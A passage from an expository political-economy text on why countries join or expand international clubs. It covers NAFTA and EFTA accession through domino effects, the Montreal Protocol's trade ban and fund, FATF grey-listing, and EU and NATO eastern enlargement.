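| All three pairs | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The rows follow the order of events in North America, with Mexico as A, the United States as B and Canada as C. After B and C sign, A's firms gain by signing with B, though they remain worse off than at the start. A's deal with B then cuts profits in C from 105 to 93, which gives C a reason to seek a three-way agreement. Once all three have signed, profits return to their starting level, and the lasting gain goes to consumers through lower prices.

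A could have signed with B at the beginning and raised its firms' profits to 105. In the model its government does not, because higher profits would attract new firms that soon compete the gain away, which leaves existing firms little reason to pay for lobbying. They have more reason to lobby when they are losing profits. Firms that have already paid for their factories close only slowly, and no new firms enter an industry with poor profits, so existing firms keep whatever their lobbying recovers. The government signs if recovering part of the loss matters more to it than domestic opposition to the deal.

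The table also shows why members might keep an applicant out. Firms in B and C earn 105 while A is excluded and 100 once A has free trade with both. Baldwin and Jaimovich cite a 1996 model by Sang-Seung Yi in which global free trade is a stable outcome if anyone may join, but not necessarily if members can veto newcomers. Members of an international club have such a veto by definition, so the domino theory explains applications better than admissions. In the table, B does best with separate deals, yet the United States accepted a three-way agreement. Cameron thinks its motives were more geopolitical than economic, and the model leaves out geopolitical motives.

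### Five applicants, three entries

The European Community's plan to remove its remaining internal trade barriers by the end of 1992 set off a wave of membership applications in the late 1980s. Members had already abolished tariffs among themselves, but barriers such as differing product standards and border checks remained. EFTA countries had traded industrial goods with the Community almost tariff-free since the 1970s, and the plan raised no barriers against them. But it lowered costs for their competitors inside the Community, and large Swedish companies began to put more of their investment there.

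In January 1989 the Commission's president, Jacques Delors, offered the EFTA states a closer association, partly to put off applications for membership. This led to the European Economic Area, which took effect in 1994 and left out farming and fishing. Norway still trades in the single market through it. Austria applied for full membership in July 1989 without waiting for this arrangement. Sweden applied in 1991, and Finland, Switzerland and Norway in 1992. Finland's paper mills competed directly with Sweden's, so Sweden's application made staying out more worrying for Finland.

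The end of the Cold War is a competing explanation, because Austria, Finland and Sweden were neutral and had avoided a bloc closely tied to the Western alliance. Austria applied four months before the Berlin Wall fell, so the end of the Cold War explains its application less well. Finland applied only after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and many Finns wanted membership as much for security as for trade.

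Four EFTA governments held referendums on joining the EU in 1994, roughly from the most enthusiastic country to the least, hoping that each yes would influence the next vote. Two-thirds of Austrians voted yes in June, 57 per cent of Finns in October and just over half of Swedes on 13 November. All three countries joined in January 1995. Norwegians voted last, on 28 November, when the disadvantages of staying out were greatest, but 52 per cent voted no.

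Norway lost little by refusing membership because it was already in the European Economic Area. In the payoff example, joining was worth 8 and staying outside was worth 5, but for Norway the association might have been worth 9. Oil exports also made it less dependent on selling manufactured goods to the EU, and farmers and fishermen expected to lose from membership. Many of their arguments had prevailed in 1972. Exporters have much less reason to press for full membership when they can get most of a club's benefits without it.

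In December 1992, 50.3 per cent of Swiss voters and a majority of the cantons rejected even the European Economic Area, although the main business associations had campaigned for it. The government then suspended its application to join the European Community. Baldwin's mechanism works through firms that lobby a government, but a referendum gives the decision to voters, who mostly do not work for exporters and may care more about sovereignty or immigration.

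Baldwin allows for this by assuming that each country has some resistance to joining, and his domino effect stops where that resistance outweighs the losses from staying out. The explanation would be circular if the refusals were the only evidence of resistance, but Norwegians had already rejected the Community in 1972, and three-quarters of Swiss voters had rejected membership of the United Nations in 1986.

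Swiss exporters still wanted access to the EU market after 1992. Their government signed seven agreements with the EU in 1999, including on product testing, air transport and the free movement of people. In December 2024 negotiators agreed on a further package under which Switzerland would adopt new EU rules in the areas the agreements cover. Pressure from exporters brought Switzerland closer to being an adherent without making it a member.

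### Measuring contagion

A few countries in one decade are too small a sample to separate the domino effect from the effect of the end of the Cold War. Early statistical tests therefore looked at several EU enlargements together. André Sapir estimated in a 1997 study, summarized by Baldwin and Jaimovich, that non-members' loss of trade tended to jump just before each enlargement. This timing fits the domino theory, but firms may also have changed their trade because they expected the enlargement.

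Baldwin and Jaimovich tested the theory on a much larger set of countries. They measured how exposed each country was to its partners' agreements by multiplying two trade shares. If a country sends 40 per cent of its exports to a neighbour, and the neighbour signs an agreement with a country that supplies 20 per cent of the neighbour's imports, the first country's exposure is 0.4 times 0.2, or 0.08. If it sent only 5 per cent of its exports to the neighbour, its exposure would be 0.01. The contagion index is the sum of these products over all of the neighbour's agreements. They fixed the trade shares at values estimated for the start of the period, so that later agreements could not distort them.

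The data covered 113 countries from 1977 to 2005, with 4,466 pairs of countries and 100,116 yearly observations. Each pair stayed in the data until it signed an agreement, which happened in 0.7 per cent of the observations. When the index was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between observations, the odds of signing were 43 per cent higher, or 52 per cent higher if only full free-trade agreements were counted. For a pair with the average chance of signing, a 43 per cent increase in the odds raises that chance from about 0.7 to 1 per cent a year. The effect weakened as exposure grew.

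Baldwin and Jaimovich then replaced the real trade shares with random ones, and the effect disappeared. With the real shares, the effect held under several other statistical methods, while four measures of events in the world trade system, such as whether a negotiating round was under way, explained almost nothing. The journal version, Baldwin and Jaimovich (2012), reaches the same main conclusion. Jaimovich (2010), in *A Bayesian spatial probit estimation of Free Trade Agreement contagion*, also found a domino-like pattern in a separate test that compared countries at one point in time.

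But contagion is one influence among several. Each standard deviation of distance between two countries cut the odds by 58 per cent, and differences between their political systems cut them by 46 per cent. Adding the contagion index barely improved the model's fit.

Agreements could also spread without anyone fearing exclusion. *The Growth of Bilateralism* (Baier, Bergstrand and Mariutto, 2010) contrasts the domino explanation with "tariff complementarity", in which countries that have signed one agreement tend to want lower tariffs on outsiders too, making the next agreement easier. Baldwin and Jaimovich found that countries with more of their exports already under agreements were more likely to sign again, by nearly as much as contagion predicted. That could reflect lower tariffs or practice at negotiating. Their results concern pairs of countries that both wanted a deal, and do not measure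 how often a club turned applicants away.

### Did Mexico want to be bound?

The main objection to Gruber's reading of NAFTA is that Mexico's government wanted the agreement for its own reasons. Mexico joined GATT in 1986 and cut its highest tariff from 100 per cent in 1985 to 20 per cent by the end of 1987, before the Canada–US deal took effect. Salinas won a disputed election in 1988 and could not be sure that the next president would keep these reforms. A treaty with the United States would make them harder to reverse. Greece, Spain and Portugal had used Community membership in a similar way, to protect democracy. *Reform from Without versus Reform from Within*, a study of Mexican economic policy, describes the ruling party pushing market reforms from above while NAFTA and the WTO added pressure from abroad.

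According to the Wilson Center's *Long NAFTA and Now*, Salinas and his team made the decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 1990, as the collapse of communism made them ask what Mexico's place in the world would be. They worried that investors would now favour Eastern Europe. Their fear of being left behind did not come from a club that others had founded, so it fits Gruber's theory only loosely.

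Mexico's decision to join NAFTA shows only that it preferred joining to staying out. If its payoff was 10 before the Canada–US deal and 5 outside NAFTA, it would have joined reluctantly for a payoff of 8 and eagerly for 12. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how Mexico would have ranked NAFTA against a world with neither agreement, which no longer existed. Salinas's statements at the time are no guide. Lusztig and James note that in the spring of 1990 he was so worried about a backlash at home that he denied seeking a trade deal while exploring one.

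The terms Mexico accepted are better evidence of whether it joined willingly. A government that joins against its will should ask for exceptions and easy ways out, as Italy did with its wide currency margins, while one that wants to bind its successors should accept strict terms. Mexico gave up the lighter obligations that developing countries usually claim in trade talks. It also agreed to let foreign investors sue it before international arbitrators, which Mexican governments had long opposed on principle, though it insisted on keeping its oil industry closed to foreign ownership. On balance, this looks more like willing entry, at least by the government. Owners of protected factories may well have had Gruber's payoffs, and the Canada–US deal made it harder for them to argue that Mexico could carry on as before.

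An even better test is what the other members do if the most powerful one leaves before the agreement takes effect, because they can still return to their old position. The United States and eleven other countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact, in 2016, and President Donald Trump withdrew in January 2017. The remaining eleven, including Canada and Mexico, could have dropped the pact, but they signed a nearly identical one in 2018. They suspended 22 provisions, most of which the United States had asked for, including longer protection for some medicines. Some of them hoped that the Americans would return, which is a reason to keep the pact. Still, they seem to have wanted most of the agreement for its own sake and to have accepted the suspended rules mainly to gain access to the American market.

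## The ozone treaty and the money-laundering task force

A free-trade area still helps its members when a neighbour stays out, but some other clubs achieve little unless outsiders change their conduct too. If ten countries stop making a gas that destroys the ozone layer, an eleventh can make more of it, and if ten force their banks to report suspicious deposits, criminals can use banks in an eleventh. These effects of one state's conduct on others are called spillovers. Because members cannot contain them among themselves, they have a reason to recruit outsiders, whereas Mexico and the EFTA states had to ask.

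The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering. Each began with no more than about two dozen governments, and nearly every state has now accepted the rules of both. The Protocol's members brought every state in, but FATF still has only about 40 members. Some 160 other countries and territories have committed to its standards without having a vote on them.

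### A ban, a delay and a fund

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in fridges, air conditioners and spray cans. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people everywhere from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In September 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required rich members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

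The signatories feared that CFC production would move to countries that had not signed, so they used Article 4 of the treaty to restrict trade with those countries. The 1987 wording, given in *Article 4* from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect on 1 January 1989. Members also had to list products that contained CFCs, such as fridges, and later stop importing those from non-members. But they could exempt a non-member that kept to the treaty's limits and reported its data. An index in UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* lists a 1992 decision that applied this exemption to Colombia. The founders evidently cared more about whether outsiders limited CFCs than whether they joined.

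Article 5 of the 1987 Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year.

This was not enough for China and India, which had more than a third of the world's people and stayed out in 1987. Both could make CFCs for their own large markets, so an import ban worried them less than it worried small exporters. They also argued that rich countries had done nearly all the damage and should pay for the remedy. In London in June 1990 the members decided to set up a fund to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

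The London meeting also changed who controlled the treaty. Under the 1987 rules, members could tighten the limits on existing chemicals by a two-thirds majority, but only if that majority accounted for at least half of members' total consumption, which favoured rich countries. The amended treaty requires the two-thirds to include a majority of developing members and a majority of the others. Developing countries therefore gained a collective veto over tighter limits that bind even members that vote against them. They also hold half the seats on the fund's executive committee. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

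### Why the ban makes joining pay

The economist Scott Barrett has long argued that the trade ban changed the kind of problem governments faced. In State of the Planet (2019), a Columbia University news site, he contrasted the Montreal Protocol with the Paris Agreement on climate change. Each country has a reason to do less under Paris whatever the others do, whereas what a country wants to do under the Protocol depends on how many others have joined.

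Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 20 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all 100 give up CFCs, each pays 20 and gets 100. But a country gets only 1 from its own action, so it is 19 better off staying out, however many others have joined.

Now suppose that each country's trade in CFCs and products containing them is worth 0.5 per partner, and that members ban this trade with non-members. When *k* other countries have joined, a country that joins keeps its trade with them, worth 0.5*k*, and loses its trade with the remaining outsiders, worth 0.5(99 − *k*). After subtracting the 19, its gain from joining is *k* − 68.5.

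| Other countries that have joined | Gain from joining, no ban | With the ban | With the ban, and a fund paying half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19 | −68.5 | −58.5 |
| 40 | −19 | −28.5 | −18.5 |
| 69 | −19 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 99 | −19 | 30.5 | 40.5 |

A country gains by joining once 69 others have joined, and each new member increases that gain. Below that number, members do better to leave, and the treaty collapses. The ban therefore makes two outcomes stable, one where everyone joins and one where nobody does, but it cannot determine which will happen. This is why Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that tying trade to a shared benefit creates at best a coordination game, in which countries want to do what the others do.

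The Protocol's founders dealt with this by delaying its start until at least eleven states had ratified it and those states accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. In the example, countries can safely ratify a treaty early if it needs 70 members to start. If too few others follow, the early ones have no obligations, and if enough do, they are better off than without a treaty. The fund also helped by lowering the number of other members needed to make joining worthwhile for a poor country, from 69 to 59 in the example.

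A country that the ban hurt badly would be a more direct test. South Korea, which exported fridges and cars, joined in 1992, the year before members were due to stop importing products containing CFCs from non-members. China and India, which needed the trade less, held out for money. This fits Barrett's account, but most developing countries joined when both the ban and the fund were in place, so we cannot separate their effects using the dates. Members also had their own reasons to cut CFCs. The United States had banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and DuPont, the largest producer, had substitutes to sell and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

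Trade bans also have to be believable. Outsiders may doubt that a government will stop imports, because doing so hurts its own buyers. The ban on CFC imports cost members little and protected their chemical companies from foreign rivals. Making almost anything emits carbon dioxide, so a similar ban would disrupt most trade. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. He and other economists see a second success in the treaty on pollution from ships, whose members allow only ships that meet its technical standards into their ports. They argue in their 2024 commentary, *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, that each country that joins such a treaty increases the pressure on the rest.

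The members are now using the same method on hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. More than 160 states have ratified the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases these gases down. Its ban on trade with non-parties, which required at least 70 ratifications, does not start until 2033. The members agreed a budget of $965 million for the fund for 2024 to 2026.

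### How forty members set rules for two hundred jurisdictions

The leaders of the G7 created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 to stop drug traffickers from moving their profits through banks. Its 16 founding members were the G7 governments, the European Commission and eight other countries with relevant experience, among them Switzerland and Luxembourg, according to FATF's own history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). In 1990 FATF issued 40 Recommendations, which require states to make money laundering a crime and banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. It added rules on the financing of terrorism within months of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

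FATF had 28 members by 1992, nearly all of them rich. It has grown slowly since then, mainly by adding large economies such as Brazil, Russia, China and India. Its members looked for strategically important countries that would improve its regional balance. In 2026 FATF listed 38 countries and territories as members, including Indonesia, which joined in 2023, and Russia, which the other members suspended in February 2023. The European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council bring the total to 40.

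Other states take part through nine regional bodies, the first dating from the early 1990s. Each body endorses FATF's standards and evaluates its own members against them. The regional bodies are associate members of FATF, and their countries can comment on draft evaluations, but the full members decide what the standards require. Joining a regional body is only partly voluntary. Under the procedure FATF described in 2019, it could investigate a country for refusing to belong to one or to have an evaluation published on time.

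In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries and from international bodies check a country's laws against each of the 40 Recommendations. They also judge how well its system achieves 11 outcomes, such as preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. In 2019 a country came under review if, for example, it fell clearly short on 20 or more Recommendations or scored low on at least six outcomes. If it then made too little progress, FATF could list it publicly.

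FATF's grey list names countries that have agreed a plan with it to fix their weaknesses, and its black list names those that have failed to do so. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported that FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list on 30 October 2026. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar stayed on the black list. FATF asks states to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but for Myanmar it asks only for closer checks on transactions.

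Grey-listing carries no legal penalty. *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), by the political scientist Julia Morse, explains why governments still fear it, and she summarized the argument in a 2023 talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. Regulators fine banks heavily for handling dirty money (Standard Chartered paid $1.1 billion for laundering and sanctions failures), but do not tell them exactly which customers are risky. FATF's list gives banks a simple measure to use in their risk models. They then delay payments to listed countries, charge more for them or close accounts. Banks inside a listed country lose business and press their own government for stricter regulation, which banks rarely ask for. Morse calls this process unofficial market enforcement.

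### What listing changes

Morse reports that fewer than ten countries had made financing terrorism a crime in 2001. In 2009 about a fifth of the countries that FATF did not later list had strong laws against it, while none of those it later listed did. A listed country was almost certain to have adopted such a law within five years of being listed, while the chance for an unlisted country was about 25 per cent. Countries that relied heavily on cross-border banking acted fastest. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower than many listed countries.

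Some of that gap follows from how the list works. FATF picks countries because their laws are weak, tells each one which laws to pass and keeps it on the list until it acts. Listed countries therefore have a specific task and a deadline, which unlisted countries with weak laws lack. That is still an effect of listing, but it does not show that lost money caused the change.

Findings on the financial effects of listing are less consistent. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, estimated that listing reduced bank lending to a country by about 14 per cent. This figure came from only ten countries because of gaps in the data on other economic conditions. When all 47 countries listed in the period and 88 unlisted ones are included, the estimated fall is about 2 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kida and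 Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a study for the International Monetary Fund, found a much larger loss of foreign capital, averaging 7.6 per cent of GDP.

Many of these studies have a weakness, because banks often react before the official announcement. To address this, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, compared money flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, and separately estimated the change over the surrounding quarters. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million for a country that produces $10 billion a quarter. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. After delisting, countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. An earlier study they discuss, which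 used records of messages between banks, found that grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments but sent about as many as before.

Listing therefore probably costs many countries money, though less than some governments expect. Those expectations may matter more than the actual losses. Turkey, a FATF member, acted only after the other members threatened to suspend it. In the Philippines, foreign bank lending changed little when the country was first listed, but fell sharply after FATF threatened to move it to a worse category.

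### Extending the rules without the vote

Spillovers explain why the members of both clubs wanted everyone to follow their rules, but who received a vote seems to have depended on whether outsiders could refuse to follow them. China and India could make CFCs at home, so the ozone treaty's members needed their consent and gave them money and a share of control to get it. Few small countries can do without payments through banks in New York or London. FATF's members therefore had go-it-alone power and could obtain the laws they wanted without admitting the countries that passed them.

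Two cases are too few to establish this, though the countries FATF has admitted point the same way. Russia and Israel were on its first public list in 2000. Russia joined in 2003 and Israel in 2018, after both had reformed their laws, while Nauru, on the same list, is still not a member. Legal form also matters, because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, whereas FATF's recommendations are not legally binding and its members can apply them to anyone. The Basel Committee of bank regulators has also written standards that many non-members follow.

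The obvious objection is that the system is unfair, because forty members decide what some 160 other jurisdictions must do and the burden is heaviest for the poorest. Morse points out that a country such as Fiji may have little financial crime and better uses for its few officials. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now often have one, partly because checks on small, risky markets cost banks more than they earn there. For a time Vanuatu and Nauru had none. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that FATF has listed over the years, with Africa the most represented region. Meanwhile the United States, which did most to create FATF, exempted American companies in March 2025 from a law that required them to report their real owners.

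FATF holds its members to the same evaluations as non-members. Its assessors visited Canada in November 2025, and it has grey-listed several members, including Greece, Turkey and South Africa, as well as Bulgaria, an EU state. In October 2024 it changed its review criteria to focus on members, rich countries and those with large financial sectors, and to review the poorest countries only when they pose a significant risk. It has also begun inviting a few non-members to meetings as guests. These changes reduce the unequal treatment, but non-members still have no vote.

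The best defence of FATF's small membership is that it decides by consensus. Admitting another 160 governments would let each of them block a new standard, the problem that Bearce and colleagues thought had weakened GATT. FATF might not have agreed its rules on terrorist financing within months if every country with weak laws had needed to approve them. But this argument doesn't rule out giving new members a vote without a veto. The ozone treaty's members admitted everyone and still tightened its limits repeatedly, because they could do so by a qualified majority.

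The other objection is that countries pass laws to get off the list and then do little with them. FATF's figures partly support this. Among the countries assessed by 2019, 44 per cent were poor at preventing the misuse of companies to hide money, 46 per cent were moderate, and none reached the top grade. Morse reports that terrorist attacks tend to become fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a strong law on terrorist financing, but she cautions that governments may pass such laws when they are already acting against terrorism in other ways. The latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years, puts more weight on results. Vietnam's case also shows that promises are not enough. It is on the grey list, and FATF put it on notice in October 2026 for slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast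 and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

Full membership does not prevent cheating either. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although members had declared almost no production of it. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities closed illegal factories. Air samples revealed the breach without factory inspections. Money laundering leaves no comparable trace, so FATF has to judge a country by its laws, its convictions and the money it confiscates.

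## NATO and EU enlargement to the east

FATF's members changed other countries' laws without giving those countries a vote, and the EU could have tried the same with its eastern neighbours. After communist rule collapsed in 1989, Central and Eastern European countries turned to Western markets. From December 1991 they signed association agreements that opened trade but gave them no say in EU decisions. But eight of them joined the EU in May 2004, along with Cyprus and Malta, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. Ten former communist states also joined NATO, the American-led military alliance, three in 1999 and seven in 2004.

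*The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig 2001), written before the accessions, asks why the EU went beyond association by promising membership in 1993 and opening talks in March 1998. Schimmelfennig's answer is rhetorical entrapment, meaning that governments that would rather have refused could not do so without openly breaking a principle they had professed for decades.

### Who wanted the newcomers

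Schimmelfennig divided the 15 members of the late 1990s into "drivers", which wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement, and "brakemen", which tried to put it off. Germany, Austria, Britain, Denmark, Finland and Sweden were drivers and the other nine were brakemen. Before Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995, the drivers had been three members out of twelve. He compared each member's share of the EU's exports to the region with its share of the EU's output, using figures for 1996. Some of the results are:

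| Member | Position | Share of exports to the region | Share of EU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Driver | 41.2% | 27.4% |
| Austria | Driver | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| Britain | Driver | 5.6% | 13.4% |
| Italy | Brakeman | 16.1% | 14.1% |
| France | Brakeman | 7.4% | 17.8% |
| Spain | Brakeman | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Portugal | Brakeman | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Most of the member states that pushed for eastern enlargement were close to the region, exported a lot to it and would be the first to suffer if it became unstable. Britain pushed for it too, although it was neither close nor a large exporter. Schimmelfennig attributes its enthusiasm to Conservative governments that expected, and wanted, a wider Community to be more loosely integrated.

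The member states that wanted to slow enlargement had good reasons to worry. By one estimate, the applicants' output equalled 3 per cent of the EU's, but their farmland equalled 44 per cent. Farm subsidies and aid to poor regions took up about 80 per cent of the budget. Under unchanged rules, enlargement would have raised spending by between a fifth and two-thirds. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland received the most from these policies and would have lost the most from any reform that made enlargement affordable. Their industries, such as textiles, also competed with Eastern Europe's. France feared that the newcomers would side with Germany.

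A government that expects to lose from enlargement may still accept it if the winners compensate it or can threaten to go ahead without it. Schimmelfennig found neither compensation nor a credible threat in the 1990s. Germany did about 9 per cent of its trade with Central and Eastern Europe and well over half with its EU partners, so it could not credibly threaten to form a separate club with the East. The applicants had even less bargaining power, since the EU accounted for 40 to 65 per cent of most applicants' trade, while the region accounted for about 5 per cent of the EU's.

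The association agreements reflected the imbalance in bargaining power between the Community and the applicants. Portugal blocked further opening of trade in textiles, France blocked concessions on beef, and Spain delayed a deal on steel. The agreements described membership as the associates' goal but not the Community's. If bargaining power had decided the outcome, the applicants would probably have stayed associates.

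### How the brakemen lost their arguments

The Community's founders let any European state apply under the 1957 treaty, which required little of them at the time. For thirty years Western leaders also spoke of a Europe of democracies that the Cold War had divided. When communism collapsed, the new governments in the east asked them to act on these statements and described membership as a return to Europe. They pointed out that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons although both were poor, and that its agreements with Greece and Turkey in the early 1960s had mentioned future membership. Václav Havel, the Czech president, warned the European Parliament in 1994 that without a wider union the continent might fall to "fools, fanatics, populists, and demagogues".

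Supporters inside the Community made the same points. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher argued in 1990 that members could not call these countries European and then say "our European Community Club is so exclusive that we won't admit them". Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, mocked governments that made "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and then opposed trade concessions on Monday.

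Schimmelfennig considers how the brakemen could have replied. They could hardly reject the principle, because their own membership rested on it. They could have accused the drivers of bad faith, and the charge would have been plausible against Britain, but Germany and the Commission wanted deeper integration as well as enlargement. They could correctly say that the applicants were not ready, but this was no reason to refuse a promise of membership, because nobody was proposing immediate entry.

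Each small concession made the next one harder to refuse. In 1991 President François Mitterrand's government signed treaties with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia that supported their hopes of joining, but France kept obstructing any commitment by the Community. Hungary's prime minister soon said publicly that he trusted Mitterrand's word. In 1992 the Commission wrote a report that treated accession almost as an agreed goal, and the governments barely discussed it. At Copenhagen in June 1993 the governments declared that the associated countries "shall become members" once they met conditions on democracy, markets and the ability to apply EU law. Talks opened with five countries in 1998, although the members had not agreed on how to reform the budget.

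Voters did not force the governments that opposed enlargement to give way. Only Hungary and Poland had majority support in polls across the member states, and no government risked losing an election by opposing enlargement. The opponents had not changed their minds either. They kept fighting over small trade concessions after accepting enlargement in principle, as one would expect if they had only been silenced.

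The choice of countries for the first talks also fits the argument. Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries' freedoms, gave the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia the same scores as most EU members. Of the five countries that had to wait, only Lithuania scored as well, and the Commission held it back because its economy was weaker.

Schimmelfennig's evidence of shame is the weak point in his argument. He admits that he cannot observe shame directly and must often infer it from the absence of objections. His most direct evidence is a memoir by Mitterrand's adviser Hubert Védrine, who wrote that the president felt morally awkward while he resisted German and Eastern European pressure. But governments may also have kept quiet because the promise committed them to little. In 1993 accession was many years away, and each member would still have a veto at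 the end.

### Long-run interests and delayed benefits

Moravcsik and Vachudova, in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement*, see little puzzle in the EU's decision to expand east. The twelve countries then in line to join together produced about 5 per cent as much as the existing members, so admitting them could do little damage. It would add 100 million consumers, calm a troubled border region and, by one projection, earn the existing members about €10 billion in the long run, more than the newcomers would cost the budget. They accept that idealism played a supporting role, but say that it is easy to be idealistic when the costs are small.

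They also object to Schimmelfennig's method. If long-term interests had led Western governments both to proclaim a united Europe and later to enlarge it, their words and deeds would match even if the words had no effect. His case depends on the claim that association without membership would have served the existing members better, and nobody can observe that alternative.

A gain to the members as a group does not explain why governments that expected to lose from enlargement agreed to it, since each had a veto. The political scientist Christina Schneider argued in a 2009 book on EU enlargement that members admit applicants on discriminatory terms for some years and give the withheld benefits to the members that would otherwise lose.

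Suppose that over ten years a newcomer gains 20 from enlargement, Germany gains 6, and Spain loses 3, so Spain would veto it. If the newcomer accepts 5 less and Spain receives that 5, Spain ends up 2 ahead, the newcomer still gains 15, and Germany gives up nothing. The newcomer agrees because staying out would be worse. Gruber saw the same weakness in Mexico and Canada, although here the newcomer expects to be better off than before.

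The terms agreed in 2002 capped EU spending in the new states at 4 per cent of their GDP. Eastern farmers started with a quarter of the direct payments that Western farmers received and did not reach the full amount until 2013. Members could also restrict workers from the new states for up to seven years. Germany and Austria used all seven, so members that had pushed for enlargement, as well as those that had resisted it, protected themselves at the new states' expense.

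The members promised membership in 1993 and opened talks in 1998, years before they settled the terms, so these deals cannot have secured their consent to either decision. The brakemen could, however, have expected to impose such terms later, as older members had done to Spain and Portugal. In a 2024 exchange about his theory, Schimmelfennig accepted that rhetoric produced the general decision to enlarge, while bargaining shaped the terms of entry.

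Shame and interests together fit the evidence better than either explanation alone. If the EU had admitted Eastern states only because refusal would be shameful, it should not have been able to pay their farmers a quarter of the normal rate. Interests alone don't fully explain why governments that expected to lose from enlargement never openly opposed it. Anghel and Jones's account of a shared pool is less help here, because the members were still keeping Eastern farm goods and steel largely out of their market when they promised membership.

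### NATO's filter and Russia's fears

Schimmelfennig extended his argument to NATO in a 2003 book. It starts from club theory and, according to CESRAN's *Book Review*, finds that self-interest cannot explain the enlargement of either NATO or the EU. NATO's founding treaty lets members invite any European state that can further its principles. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Western and communist governments recognized each state's right to choose its alliances. Fierke and Wiener (1999), in *Constructing Institutional Interests*, argue that the end of the Cold War turned this promise into a threat, because failing to honour it would now endanger the West's own identity.

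NATO, like the EU with association, first offered something short of membership. Its Partnership for Peace of 1994 involved joint exercises but no guarantee of defence. Havel and the Polish president, Lech Wałęsa, pressed for full membership. NATO published entry conditions in 1995 and admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. Bulgaria, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and the three Baltic states joined in 2004.

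Entrapment explains less about NATO's enlargement because its strongest member, the United States, came to want it. At the Madrid summit in 1997, several European allies, including France and Italy, argued for inviting Romania and Slovenia too. The United States insisted on three countries, the allies could not shame it into accepting more, and only three received invitations.

In *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (2001), Andrew Kydd applied to NATO the conjecture by Koremenos and colleagues that demanding entry rules filter out unreliable applicants. NATO required applicants to have democratic institutions, put their armed forces under civilian control and settle disputes with their neighbours. Suppose any government gains 10 from membership, but loses 4 by meeting the conditions if it means to cooperate and 12 if it does not. Only the cooperative government will meet them. If looser conditions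 cut the uncooperative government's loss to 8, both would join and NATO could not tell them apart.

The conditions for joining also changed how candidate countries behaved. Hungary signed treaties with Slovakia in 1995 and Romania in 1996 that confirmed borders and covered the rights of Hungarian minorities. NATO and the EU both passed over Slovakia in 1997 because of its authoritarian prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar. He lost power the following year, and Slovakia joined both in 2004.

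Kydd also argues that enlargement can build trust inside the alliance but destroy it outside. In an invented example, Russia thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that NATO is aggressive. An aggressive NATO would certainly enlarge, while a defensive one would do so half the time. If NATO enlarges, Russia should raise its estimate from 20 to 33 per cent (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4)). If Russia cooperates only while the estimate is below 30 per cent, enlargement ends cooperation even though NATO may be defensive. If Russia knew that a defensive NATO would also certainly enlarge, its estimate would stay at 20 per cent.

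Scholars still dispute whether enlargement damaged relations with Russia. Russia complained about it throughout the 1990s, but signed a cooperation agreement with NATO in 1997 and worked with the United States after the attacks of September 2001. Some scholars think that Russia's loss of status and the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 angered Moscow more than the new members did. The effects of the bombing and of enlargement are especially hard to separate because the bombing began less than two weeks after the first three states joined. *Evaluating NATO Enlargement* (Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson 2020) criticizes the debate for concentrating on single issues such as relations with Russia, and argues that any verdict depends on what would have happened without enlargement.

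### Entrapment or conversion?

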